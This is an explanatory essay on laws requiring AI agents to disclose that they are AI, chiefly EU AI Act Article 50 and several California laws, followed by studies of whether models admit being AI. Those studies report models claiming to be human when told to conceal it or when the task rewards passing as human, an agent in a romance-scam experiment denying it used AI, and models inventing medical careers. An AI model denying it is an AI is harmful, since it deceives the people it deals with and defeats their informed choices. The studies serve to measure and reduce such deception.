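The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, goes part of the way towards what Dennett and Schiavi wanted. Article 50(1) requires providers to design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with an AI system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear, stand out, meet any applicable accessibility rules, and reach the person by the first interaction.

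Most of the detail about agents comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all languages. Providers would still be unwise to ignore them, because the law firm Bird & Bird, in an analysis of the May draft republished by Conventus Law (2026), expects national authorities to follow them closely. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, already repeats the guidelines' main test in its advice to providers.

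### Which agents the duty covers

The European Commission sets four conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

1. It is an AI system. Traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick answers do not count.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, which means a two-way exchange in which each side can respond to the other. One question and one answer are enough, and the system may start the exchange. A spam filter does not interact in this sense.
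3. The interaction is direct. A customer who talks to an employee is not interacting with the AI tool that helps the employee to reply.
4. The other party is a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company or a program.

A provider must still disclose even if a human can step in. AI-written messages are exempt only if the people the recipient is mainly dealing with have properly reviewed and sent them. Approving a message without reading it would probably not count as proper review.

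The disclosure duty covers agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while they carry out a task. The Commission's examples include managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and making purchases. The provider of a general-purpose agent often cannot predict whom it will interact with, and should then build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including someone acting for a company. Bird & Bird pointed out that a similar default in the draft extended the duty from cases where contact with a person is certain to cases where it is plausible, which matters most for agents that browse, schedule or send messages without a fixed human counterpart.

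The fourth condition excludes background traffic between AI systems, including agents, when the output is not meant to reach a person. An agent that works through other agents is still covered if those agents deal with people directly, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by putting a second agent between the first and the person.

### The duty to name the principal

Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, providers must design agents to disclose their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know where an action came from, who delegated the authority for it and who is accountable. The hospital's agent would have to disclose that it is an AI system and that it acts for the hospital. *Show your work* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm DLA Piper, presents this disclosure as mandatory.

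The Article probably does not impose the duty. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system, and Article 50(5) covers only how and when to tell them. The guidelines are also inconsistent. Their paragraph on the substance of the notice mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party, and their default for cases where contact with a person is uncertain requires the agent to disclose itself but does not mention a principal. The Act does not use the word "agent". According to Bird & Bird, the Commission considered introducing rules on agents in a recent package of amendments and chose not to.

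The best argument for a duty to disclose whom the agent acts for is the Article's purpose. According to the Act's preamble, the information should let people make informed decisions and decide how far to trust the system. A clerk who knows only that a machine is calling can do neither very well. EU courts interpret laws in light of their purpose, but they normally choose between meanings that the wording allows. It is hard to read "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" as also meaning "informed whom the system acts for", particularly when a large fine depends on it. A provider that labelled its agent clearly but left out the hospital's name would have a good defence.

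Most honest businesses will name the principal even without the rule, since a supplier cannot deliver goods to an unnamed buyer. The rule matters more for agents whose operators want to stay hidden. MJ Rathbun's victim already knew that the agent was an AI system and needed its operator's name. Disclosing that name is the part of the guidelines with the weakest basis in the Act. An authority would also have had to find the operator before it could fine them.

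Naming a principal does not prove that an agent acts for it, since a fraudster's agent can claim to act for a hospital as easily as the hospital's own agent can. The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity verifiably where feasible, and mentions digital identity wallets as one way to do so, but does not require this for compliance.

### What counts as a notice

Providers may choose how to inform people. The European Commission does, however, list several kinds of notice that are not enough on their own:

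- a statement that appears only in terms and conditions, a web address or documentation
- a machine-readable mark that people cannot perceive, even though Article 50(2) separately requires such marks
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a purely technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", meaning large language models

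Bird & Bird observed that several of these are common practice, so many companies will have to change their notices.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders where the risk is higher, for example when a system gives financial or health advice, talks to someone in distress or acts as a companion. It also mentions situations where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it. It sets no interval, which leaves providers unsure how often to remind users, but a fixed interval would work poorly for both a two-minute call about a delivery and a two-hour conversation with a lonely teenager.

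The guidelines also require an agent to disclose what it is whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. The Article does not mention questions either, but this duty follows from it much more easily than the duty to name the principal, because an agent that answers "I'm human" negates any earlier notice.

### The hospital's email, phone call and order

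The email to the supplier's clerk is a direct interaction with a person, even though the clerk is at work and represents a company. The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an agent-generated email as an example of a suitable notice. A line at the bottom is riskier, because information that people can easily overlook does not count as clear. A suitable first line might read, "This message comes from an AI system acting for the hospital." If a hospital employee properly reviews the draft and sends it in their own name, no notice is necessary.

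On the phone, the agent must say at the start that it is an AI system. A distinctive tone can support this statement but cannot replace it. "I'm the hospital's purchasing assistant" would not be enough, because many purchasing assistants are people. If the clerk passes the call to a colleague, the agent must say so again, because the Commission interprets "first interaction" separately for each person.

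Article 50(1) is meant to inform people, so it requires no notice when the agent sends the order straight to the supplier's software and nobody is meant to read the message. It does require notice if the software shows the agent's questions to a clerk, who replies through the same channel. The provider may not know how each supplier's system works, so the safe design is to include a readable notice in every order.

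The agent should also disclose itself to the hospital employee instructing it at key steps, such as when that person authorises a purchase or receives a report, and should disclose when it has relied on another agent's output. An employee about to approve an order would then know, for example, that the delivery date came from the supplier's agent and that no person at the supplier had confirmed it.

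### Obvious machines, undercover agents and experiments

A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI system if this would be obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, a standard borrowed from EU consumer law. The provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the intended audience, and then consider what an average member of that group would notice. If the group includes children or elderly people, the provider must expect less of them. The Commission wants the exception limited to cases with "almost no doubt left", and the provider must show that its system qualifies.

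A coding tool available only to professional developers passes this test, and so does an internal procurement assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI. The hospital might rely on the exception for its own buyers, though this conflicts somewhat with the rule that agents disclose themselves at key steps. It could not rely on the exception for the supplier's clerk, who has had no such training and may reasonably expect a human caller. General knowledge that AI agents exist is not enough. A customer service chatbot and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal also fail the test. The Commission is right to interpret the exception narrowly for text, given how often people mistook language models for humans in the Turing tests.

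The other exception in Article 50(1) is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, with safeguards for other people's rights. An undercover AI agent could not do its job if it had to disclose that it is an AI. The exception is not limited to the police, but it depends on what the system is doing at the time, so an agent that sometimes works undercover must still disclose itself when it handles ordinary enquiries. The exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, such as a police chatbot.

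The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell a talking AI system from a human. A secret persuasion experiment like the Zurich one on r/changemyview might therefore be exempt from Article 50(1). Research ethics and data protection law still apply, but research ethics did not prevent the Zurich experiment.

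### Who is liable

Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for the notice. If the hospital rents an agent that a software firm sells under its own name, the firm is the provider. The hospital is the deployer, the body that uses the system under its authority, and deployers have separate duties, such as those on deepfakes. The hospital would become the provider if it built the agent itself and put it into service under its own name, or if it modified someone else's system and rebranded it. Connecting a finished product to its purchasing software would not make the hospital the provider.

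This makes sense for the AI notice, because the firm controls the design and can give every customer's agent the same opening line. The firm also has a motive to make the notice hard to switch off, because it must ensure that people are informed no matter who deploys the system. It works less well for naming the principal, because the firm learns who the principal is only when a customer sets up the agent. The firm would have to make the customer's name a required setting.

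Providers outside the EU are covered if people use their system's output in the EU, though unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself. Open-source systems are covered too, but makers of free components that are not themselves AI systems are exempt.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to an authority.

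### California's narrower approach

California's 2019 bot law probably would not apply to the hospital's agent. The law covers automated accounts on public-facing websites and apps, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), and an email or phone call to a supplier is neither. Its main section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, sets no penalty, so enforcers would presumably have to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

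The original version of AB 410 would have widened the law by requiring every bot to disclose itself before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked whether it was a bot, and never try to mislead anyone about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a requirement for all bots, including harmless ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The amendment, which protects free speech in the US, also restricts laws that compel people to speak, and some chatbots only deliver messages that a person wrote.

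The committee thought the objection debatable. Courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech and routinely uphold them, and a bot could still discuss any topic after disclosing that it is a bot. The committee also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's output becomes less connected to a human choice. That argument is stronger for autonomous agents than for a bot that someone has carefully tuned to express their own views. The bill's author nevertheless agreed to limit the bill to autonomous bots that a reasonable person could take for human, and to add civil penalties. The bill was held in a Senate committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), so it did not change the law.

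California has since passed a law on customer service, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. The law bars businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from ever presenting a customer service chatbot as a human, but it requires them to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The notice must be in the same medium as the conversation, so a line on a website would not be enough for a phone call.

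If anyone asks for a human agent during business hours, the law also requires the company to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. This may help a customer with an unusual problem more than any notice would. Only public prosecutors can sue, and the penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

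The law gives the supplier's clerk little protection because it covers individual customers who live in California, and the clerk works for the seller. It also exempts lines reserved for dealings between businesses, and hospitals' communications about providing, paying for or administering health care. A patient who contacts a large hospital's billing chatbot therefore has no right to a notice under this law.

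An older Californian rule on phone calls comes closer to the EU's paragraph 31. Before a business uses an automatic dialling device to play a recorded message, a live person must state the name, address and telephone number of the business they represent, according to the committee's summary. That person must also ask for consent to play the message and disclose any artificial voice in it. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that composes its replies during the call, since those replies are not recorded in advance.

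### Companion chatbots and false licences

Most new American disclosure laws concern companion chatbots, which keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All the states except Hawaii exempt chatbots used for business purposes, so their laws would not normally cover a purchasing agent.

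All twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is communicating with an AI system, but the trigger and timing vary. Some require a notice at the start, and others require repeated or persistent notices in long conversations. Washington will require providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, a rule that several other states apply only when the user is a minor.

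The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors, and must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

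On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that will replace the rule for minors (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It deletes the three-hour reminder and, from 1 July 2027, requires operators to give a notice in language suited to a child and reinforce it "periodically" in long conversations. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, as is usual for Californian laws, children will have no statutory right to reminders for six months. Operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion, but the law does not require the chatbot to deny having feelings.

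Several companion laws also forbid providers from letting a chatbot claim to be a mental health professional. Tobey and colleagues found similar restrictions in at least eight other state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots, including those of Illinois, Nevada and Utah. Colorado's companion law also covers other licensed professionals, such as dietitians and attorneys. Unlike an AI notice, these bans address false claims like the one in the Pennsylvania case.

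### Always, on request, or only when someone would be misled

The laws differ most in what triggers the duty to disclose.

| Law | When disclosure is due | Reminders | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Always, unless obvious or covered by the crime exception | No fixed interval; expected in riskier contexts | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, customer service | When a reasonable person is likely to be misled | None | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |
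| California, companions | As above for adults; always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors, until the new law replaces this | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| California, bot law | When the user intends to deceive for a sale or a vote | None | None in the section itself |

Requiring an agent to disclose that it is an AI only when asked would interrupt conversations the least, but it would protect only people who are already suspicious. To identify AI callers reliably, the supplier's clerk would have to ask every caller whether they were a machine. A duty to answer when asked is much more useful alongside an opening notice, because it helps people who join the conversation late or have forgotten the notice.

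Under both the EU's rule and California's reasonable-person test, a clumsy menu-driven bot could say nothing, while a fluent agent would have to disclose that it is an AI. In doubtful cases, the two differ on who has the burden of proof. An EU provider has to show that its system was obviously a machine, whereas a Californian prosecutor has to show that a reasonable person was likely to be misled. As agents become more convincing, fewer cases will be doubtful and the two rules will require much the same. The difference matters more for voice agents, which listeners could still often recognise in 2026. The EU's approach is easier to build into a product, since the provider need not reassess its notice each time the voice improves.

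None of the American laws in the table requires an agent to name its principal. American legislators have mostly written their rules for chatbots that customers contact first, and a business that runs its own customer service chatbot usually has its name on the page already. When an agent contacts strangers, they have no such page to identify its principal.

### Enforcement so far

The authorities' powers under Article 50 date from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50(1) in the four months since. It is too soon to tell whether enforcement will be weak, because an investigation and the provider's reply could easily take longer than that. In the United States, California's customer service law and nine of the twelve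 companion laws have not yet taken effect. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August that may shape how that state enforces its own.

The best-known American actions against chatbots that pose as something else, Pennsylvania's lawsuit and the Texas investigation, concern false professional qualifications. False qualifications may be easier to prove than a missing AI notice. An investigator can record a chatbot giving a licence number and use a public register to show that the number is invalid, but a case over a missing notice requires arguing that a reasonable person would have taken the chatbot for a human.

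## Whether AI models say what they are when asked

The EU guidelines require an agent to disclose that it is an AI system whenever someone asks. Whether it does so depends mostly on how a developer trained the underlying model and what the business running the agent has told it to do. A supplier's clerk who asks a caller "Am I talking to a person?" cannot see the training or the instructions.

### Why developers have to train a truthful answer

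Language models begin by learning to predict text, most of which people wrote. In that text, nearly everyone who answers the question "Are you human?" says yes. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a model that predicts what a helpful human assistant would write will therefore claim to be human. This claim is false even though the model predicted the text accurately. To correct this, developers could have a second model rewrite the answers from an AI's point of view. They can also train the model further and reward it for truthful answers.

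Training can also lead a model to hide that it is an AI. If a model is better described as an agent than as a predictor, rewarding it for passing as human would train it to lie, and the same work warns that this could make it less aligned in general.

### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written

A business that builds a product on someone else's model is what Anthropic calls an operator. It steers the model with a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before the conversation and customers normally never see. An operator may want the model to answer as "Maria from purchasing", with a particular manner and perhaps a life story. That persona can conflict with the developer's rules on honesty.

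*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the behaviour Anthropic aims for in training its general-access Claude models. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", although it may keep its opinions to itself. One clause, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing a persona. The constitution also ranks ethics, including honesty, above helpfulness to operators. Claude may therefore use a name such as Maria, but it should not claim to be a person when a customer seriously asks.

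The clause on denial mentions only users. Anthropic uses that word for people whose instructions the model should follow, so it doesn't include the supplier's clerk, who merely talks with the hospital's agent. The general rule against deceiving anyone does cover the clerk. Askell and Carlsmith concede that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) settles conflicts between instructions with a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's instructions first, those of the developer who builds a product on the model second, and the user's third. Most of the document consists of defaults that developers and users can override, within limits that OpenAI fixes at the platform level. A persona instruction can therefore override a default but not a platform-level rule, so the clerk's protection depends on the level at which OpenAI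 puts honesty about being an AI. *Our approach to the Model Spec* justifies the chain of command by the value OpenAI places on human autonomy and intellectual freedom. That is a good reason to let people customise their own assistants, but a weaker reason to let a business decide what strangers may find out about its agent.

OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should deal with teenagers.

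Operators can also require their agents to be honest about being AI. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. One of the agent's three rules was never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

### Disclosure by design

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, wants truthful answers about being an AI to be a fixed property of every conversational model. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model should say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. A deployer can leave a notice off a web page, and a phone call has no page for one. Marks in the output usually require special tools to read. But anyone can ask in the middle of a call, and people who don't want reminders need not ask.

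The proposal requires an explicit answer, so a joke or a change of subject would not be enough. The behaviour must also be built into the model, through training or through filters tied so closely to the model that a deployer could not easily remove them.

Gausen and colleagues distinguish a system's identity from its role. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity, and the only truthful answer an AI system can give is no. "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a maths tutor?" are questions about a role, and the system may answer yes to either while it plays that role. They also treat "Are you a woman?" as a question about a role, since a persona can have a gender.

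This distinction lets companions and tutors work normally, but the clerk might still not learn that the agent is an AI. "Are you the hospital's purchasing assistant?" is a question about a role, so the agent could truthfully say yes. The distinction also works poorly for licensed professions. A system can do a tutor's work without being a person, but it cannot hold a psychiatrist's licence, so a "yes" to "Are you a licensed psychiatrist?" is false, as in the Pennsylvania case. A sound rule would treat questions about qualifications as strictly as questions about being human.

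The researchers considered a simpler scheme, in which a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" would make any model disclose what it is. They rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, companies around the world would have to agree on one, and slightly different wording might not work. Attackers would also know which input to train a model to ignore.

Gausen and colleagues suggest four technical measures, all of which developers already use for other safety purposes:

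- In reinforcement learning from feedback, people or a stronger model score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Honesty about being an AI would become part of the score. The risk is that the model learns to begin everything with "As an AI", which would spoil fiction and annoy everyone else.
- In constitutional AI, developers write a principle in ordinary language, and the model criticises and revises its own answers in light of it. Such a principle is easy to read and edit, but it may overlook cases such as role-play or conflict with other principles.
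- In adversarial training, developers train the model on prompts that have previously made it hide what it is. It should learn that an operator may change its style but not its honesty about being an AI.
- An output filter detects a question about identity, then inserts a disclosure or blocks an evasive answer. Developers can update it without retraining the model, but attackers may be able to trick or remove it.

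Adversarial training looks the most relevant, because most failures occur when a system prompt pushes the model not to say what it is. None of the four measures would constrain someone who downloads an open model, since they can retrain it and remove the filter.

Like any duty to disclose only when asked, the proposal does not help people who don't suspect they are dealing with an AI. The researchers give the example of someone who receives a ransom demand in a relative's cloned voice.

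### How people actually ask

The AI Security Institute also published *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask about identity and how models answer. The researchers first surveyed a representative sample of 503 people in the UK. They found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in commercial settings, particularly customer service. To find rarer and more serious cases, the researchers also read 50 Reddit threads on the subject.

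Together, the survey and the threads yielded 356 reports. In 302 of them, a business or other service seemed to be using AI without making this clear. Nine of these involved cold outreach, in which the caller or writer contacts a stranger, as the hospital's agent does. Another 47 reports involved deception, such as financial scams and fake dating profiles. The remaining seven came from people who knew that their companion or therapist was an AI but could lose sight of this over time. The proportions do not show how common each problem is, because the researchers chose the Reddit threads by topic.

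They then showed imagined conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what each person would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. The participants typed or recorded 3,152 responses in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi and French.

| What people did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the other party's life or role | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
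| Asked for something a machine might be unable to do | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a known weakness of AI systems | 3.2% | Asking a customer service agent for a pancake recipe |
| Did not ask about identity | 37.3% | Checking the story some other way, or ending the conversation |

Disclosure by design would cover only the direct questions, fewer than a third of the total. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some people in the last group misunderstood the task. People least often used the kind of tricks that worked best in the Turing tests. They were especially reluctant to ask directly in dating conversations, probably because the question would insult a real person. People with more experience of AI asked directly more often, which suggests that the habit can spread.

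### How models answered

The researchers tested 17 text models and 6 speech models using only the direct questions. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instructions about disclosure. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the answers into clear disclosures, evasions and claims to be human, and its labels closely matched human labels on 305 samples. Only clear disclosures counted as success, so a low score may reflect evasive answers as well as false ones.

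The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate in text, at 92%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 52%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time and its older GPT-4o only 13%. All the Google models were among the lowest in both text and speech.

The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did, explaining 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. The language in which the question was asked made little difference. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time for some questions, although all of them asked directly. A developer who tests a product with only "Are you an AI?" and a few variations could easily overestimate how often it discloses.

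Models also disclosed that they were AI less often when playing a scammer or a fake date, where people most need a truthful answer, than when playing a customer service agent. None of the system prompts mentioned disclosure.

A harder test used the three best text models and the three best speech models. Without a role, they disclosed that they were AI 75% to 91% of the time. Giving them a role reduced this to between 52% and 78%, and an instruction to stay in character reduced it further. A single sentence telling them to conceal that they were AI reduced it to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5% with that sentence, despite the rule in its constitution. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After twenty turns, the same model might disclose more often in one scenario and less often in another, although OpenAI's GPT-Audio models showed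 a worrying decline.

The institute's earlier test, which Gausen and colleagues ran on six text models, had a similar result. With a plain "helpful assistant" prompt, most of the models, though not Hume's EVI, disclosed that they were AI almost every time. A simple human persona reduced most models' disclosure rates to below 50%, and an instruction to conceal reduced all of them to below 1.5%. When the prompt contained both the instruction to conceal and a sentence requiring disclosure, rates were still below 25%.

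In the earlier test, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often when speaking than when writing, but in *RealityTest* all four models compared in both forms did so slightly less often in speech. Neither result establishes that speech itself makes models more or less honest. The earlier test used synthetic voices, while *RealityTest* used recordings of people, and its spoken questions differed from its written ones.

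### Invented careers

People seeking advice may care more about where the adviser's expertise comes from than about whether the adviser is a machine. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model played a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician, and answered four questions about its knowledge, such as how it had acquired that knowledge. Diep counted any acknowledgement of being an AI as disclosure, including a description of the model's training or a denial of human experience.

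With no persona or a plain AI assistant persona, the models said they were AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With a professional persona, they did so in 36.2% of answers on average, with rates from 60.1% for the financial adviser to 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also gave sensible warnings about the limits of its knowledge, which could make the invented career more believable.

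These rates are not directly comparable with those in *RealityTest*, because nobody asked Diep's models whether they were AI. A model that talks about its medical residency might still answer that question truthfully. Diep also used only one wording for each persona, so the neurosurgeon's low score may reflect the prompt's "25 years of experience" more than the specialty. Still, the audit shows that testing a model without its persona can be badly misleading. Using a larger model does not solve the problem, since size explained very little of the variation.

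In a second experiment, Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Calling the persona a role-play lowered it to 12.4%, perhaps because this made the invented career part of the role. The specific sentence raised disclosure in most of the models, but the effect ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

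The hospital, or the firm that supplies its agent, should add such a sentence, since doing so takes almost no effort. It works when a persona has only left the model unsure what to do. The institute's results suggest that it would be much less effective if an operator added a contrary instruction.

### When concealment helps with the task

Hiding that it is a machine may help an agent reach its goal. For example, the hospital's agent might find that a supplier gives better prices to human buyers. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading language models on IsThisABotBench, a benchmark for agents. All eight obeyed an operator's instruction to conceal that they were AI. Without such an instruction, seven still claimed to be human when the task rewarded passing as human.

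This second result is more troubling for honest businesses. A hospital that never intended to deceive anyone might still deceive suppliers just by telling its agent to get the lowest price. Its instructions would contain nothing a lawyer could object to, and it might not discover the deception without reading the transcripts. Wynne notes that disclosure laws, developers' specifications and platforms' policies all share the principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI, and asks who should be responsible for making models' behaviour match it. The developer is best placed to change the model's default, but an operator can at least test its agent on tasks where lying would help it succeed.

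### A denial in a romance scam

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance and then persuade the victim to invest in a fake scheme. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 had used it in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

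To test how well an AI could build trust on its own, the researchers had 22 volunteers message two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were people. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and told to deny being an AI. The other was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The volunteers trusted the agent significantly more. When each partner finally asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human.

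The quality of the conversation may not fully explain the gap, because the agent recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app. Real scammers also have months of practice. But the volunteers, who were told to chat with each partner for at least fifteen minutes a day, sent most of their messages to the agent, and several praised it as a good listener.

Some of them became suspicious, and one asked the agent whether it was using AI to reply. The agent answered that it was typing between work projects, and the person believed it. The denial left this person more confident than before, so asking had done harm. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five ordinary questions about being an AI, twenty times each. With the agent's instructions in place, the models never disclosed that they were AIs.

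### How far the results apply to newer models

The models named in these studies came out between 2024 and early 2026, and companies have since replaced many of them. OpenAI, for example, began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the models on sale in December 2026.

Newer models are also not necessarily more honest. GPT-5.1 did far better than GPT-4o in *RealityTest*, which suggests that a developer can improve disclosure considerably between generations. But Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed less often than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The weakness under contrary instructions appeared in models from every developer tested for it, and it arises because models follow the system prompt, which is a behaviour operators pay for. A buyer should therefore test each new version with the prompt its agent will use.

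### Should fiction suspend the rule?

Many people ask a model to play a human character and would enjoy the story less if the character kept mentioning that it was software. Disclosure by design already allows for this, because the model can stay in character until someone asks. A wider exception would let the character claim to be human even when asked.

There is a case for letting a model claim to be human within a story. A user who set up the story already knows it is an AI, so the claim doesn't deceive them. In a detective story about androids, for example, one character may need to ask another whether he is human and be lied to. Anthropic's rule appears to leave room for such scenes, since it protects users who "sincerely" want to know.

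The same words can be part of the story or a serious question. *RealityTest* includes only seven reports of fading awareness, but they describe the people whom a wide exception would fail. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for months may ask "Are you real?" in the same tone as everything else. If the model wrongly treats that as part of the story, it may confirm a false and possibly harmful belief. If it wrongly treats a line of dialogue as serious, it interrupts the story for a sentence. The second mistake does much less harm, so when the meaning is unclear, the model should disclose that it is an AI and then offer to continue.

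A code phrase makes more sense for a storytelling service than as a universal rule. The service could tell users at the start which phrase always gets a truthful answer about whether they are talking to an AI. The phrase should not be the only way to get that answer, because a confused or distressed person is the least likely to remember it.

Only the person who might be deceived can agree to an AI posing as human. An operator cannot agree for its customers, nor a user for strangers. If a hospital employee asks an agent to play a human named Maria for fun, nobody is misled. If the employee then has Maria phone a supplier, the clerk who answers has not agreed to the pretence and is entitled to a truthful answer when asking whether Maria is an AI. Children are a harder case because a child may ask for a human friend without understanding what they are agreeing to, so an agent should always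 answer a child's direct question truthfully.

### What an answer proves

Suppose the supplier's clerk receives 200 calls, half of them from machines, and asks every caller directly whether they are AI. If all the humans answer truthfully and the machines disclose 92% of the time, like the best text model in *RealityTest*, 92 machines will say they are AI and 8 will not. Of the 108 callers who do not say they are AI, about 7% are machines, compared with 50% of all callers.

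Now suppose that the operators have told their agents to conceal what they are, and the agents disclose only 3% of the time. The 97 machines that do not admit it make up 49% of the remaining 197 callers. Before asking, the clerk put the chance of a machine at 50%, so the clerk learns almost nothing from a "no". The clerk cannot tell which kind of operator is behind a call, and a dishonest operator will choose concealment. A "no" is therefore weakest as evidence in calls from dishonest operators, where the clerk most needs to know.

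A "yes" is much better evidence, because few people have a reason to pretend to be a machine. Even if one human caller in a hundred did so, machines would make up 92 of the 93 callers who said yes in the first case, and three out of four in the second. The main exceptions are sites like Moltbook, where people pose as agents, and disputes in which someone wants to blame a machine for their own decision.

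An inspector who already knows that a company's phone agent is an AI can still call it, ask whether it is one, and record a false "no" as evidence against whoever is responsible for the agent. Because the wording of the question affects the answer so much, the inspector should ask in many different ways. The inspector should also test the product as customers encounter it, with its persona and instructions in place.

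## How disclosure changes what people do

A clerk who learns that a caller is a machine might check the order more carefully, hang up, or carry on as before. Researchers have observed all three reactions, and how people react depends heavily on the setting.

### Two experiments from 2019

*Machines vs. Humans* (2019), by Xueming Luo and colleagues, reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became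 curt and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. The fall was smaller among customers with experience of AI, and when the bot disclosed later in the call.

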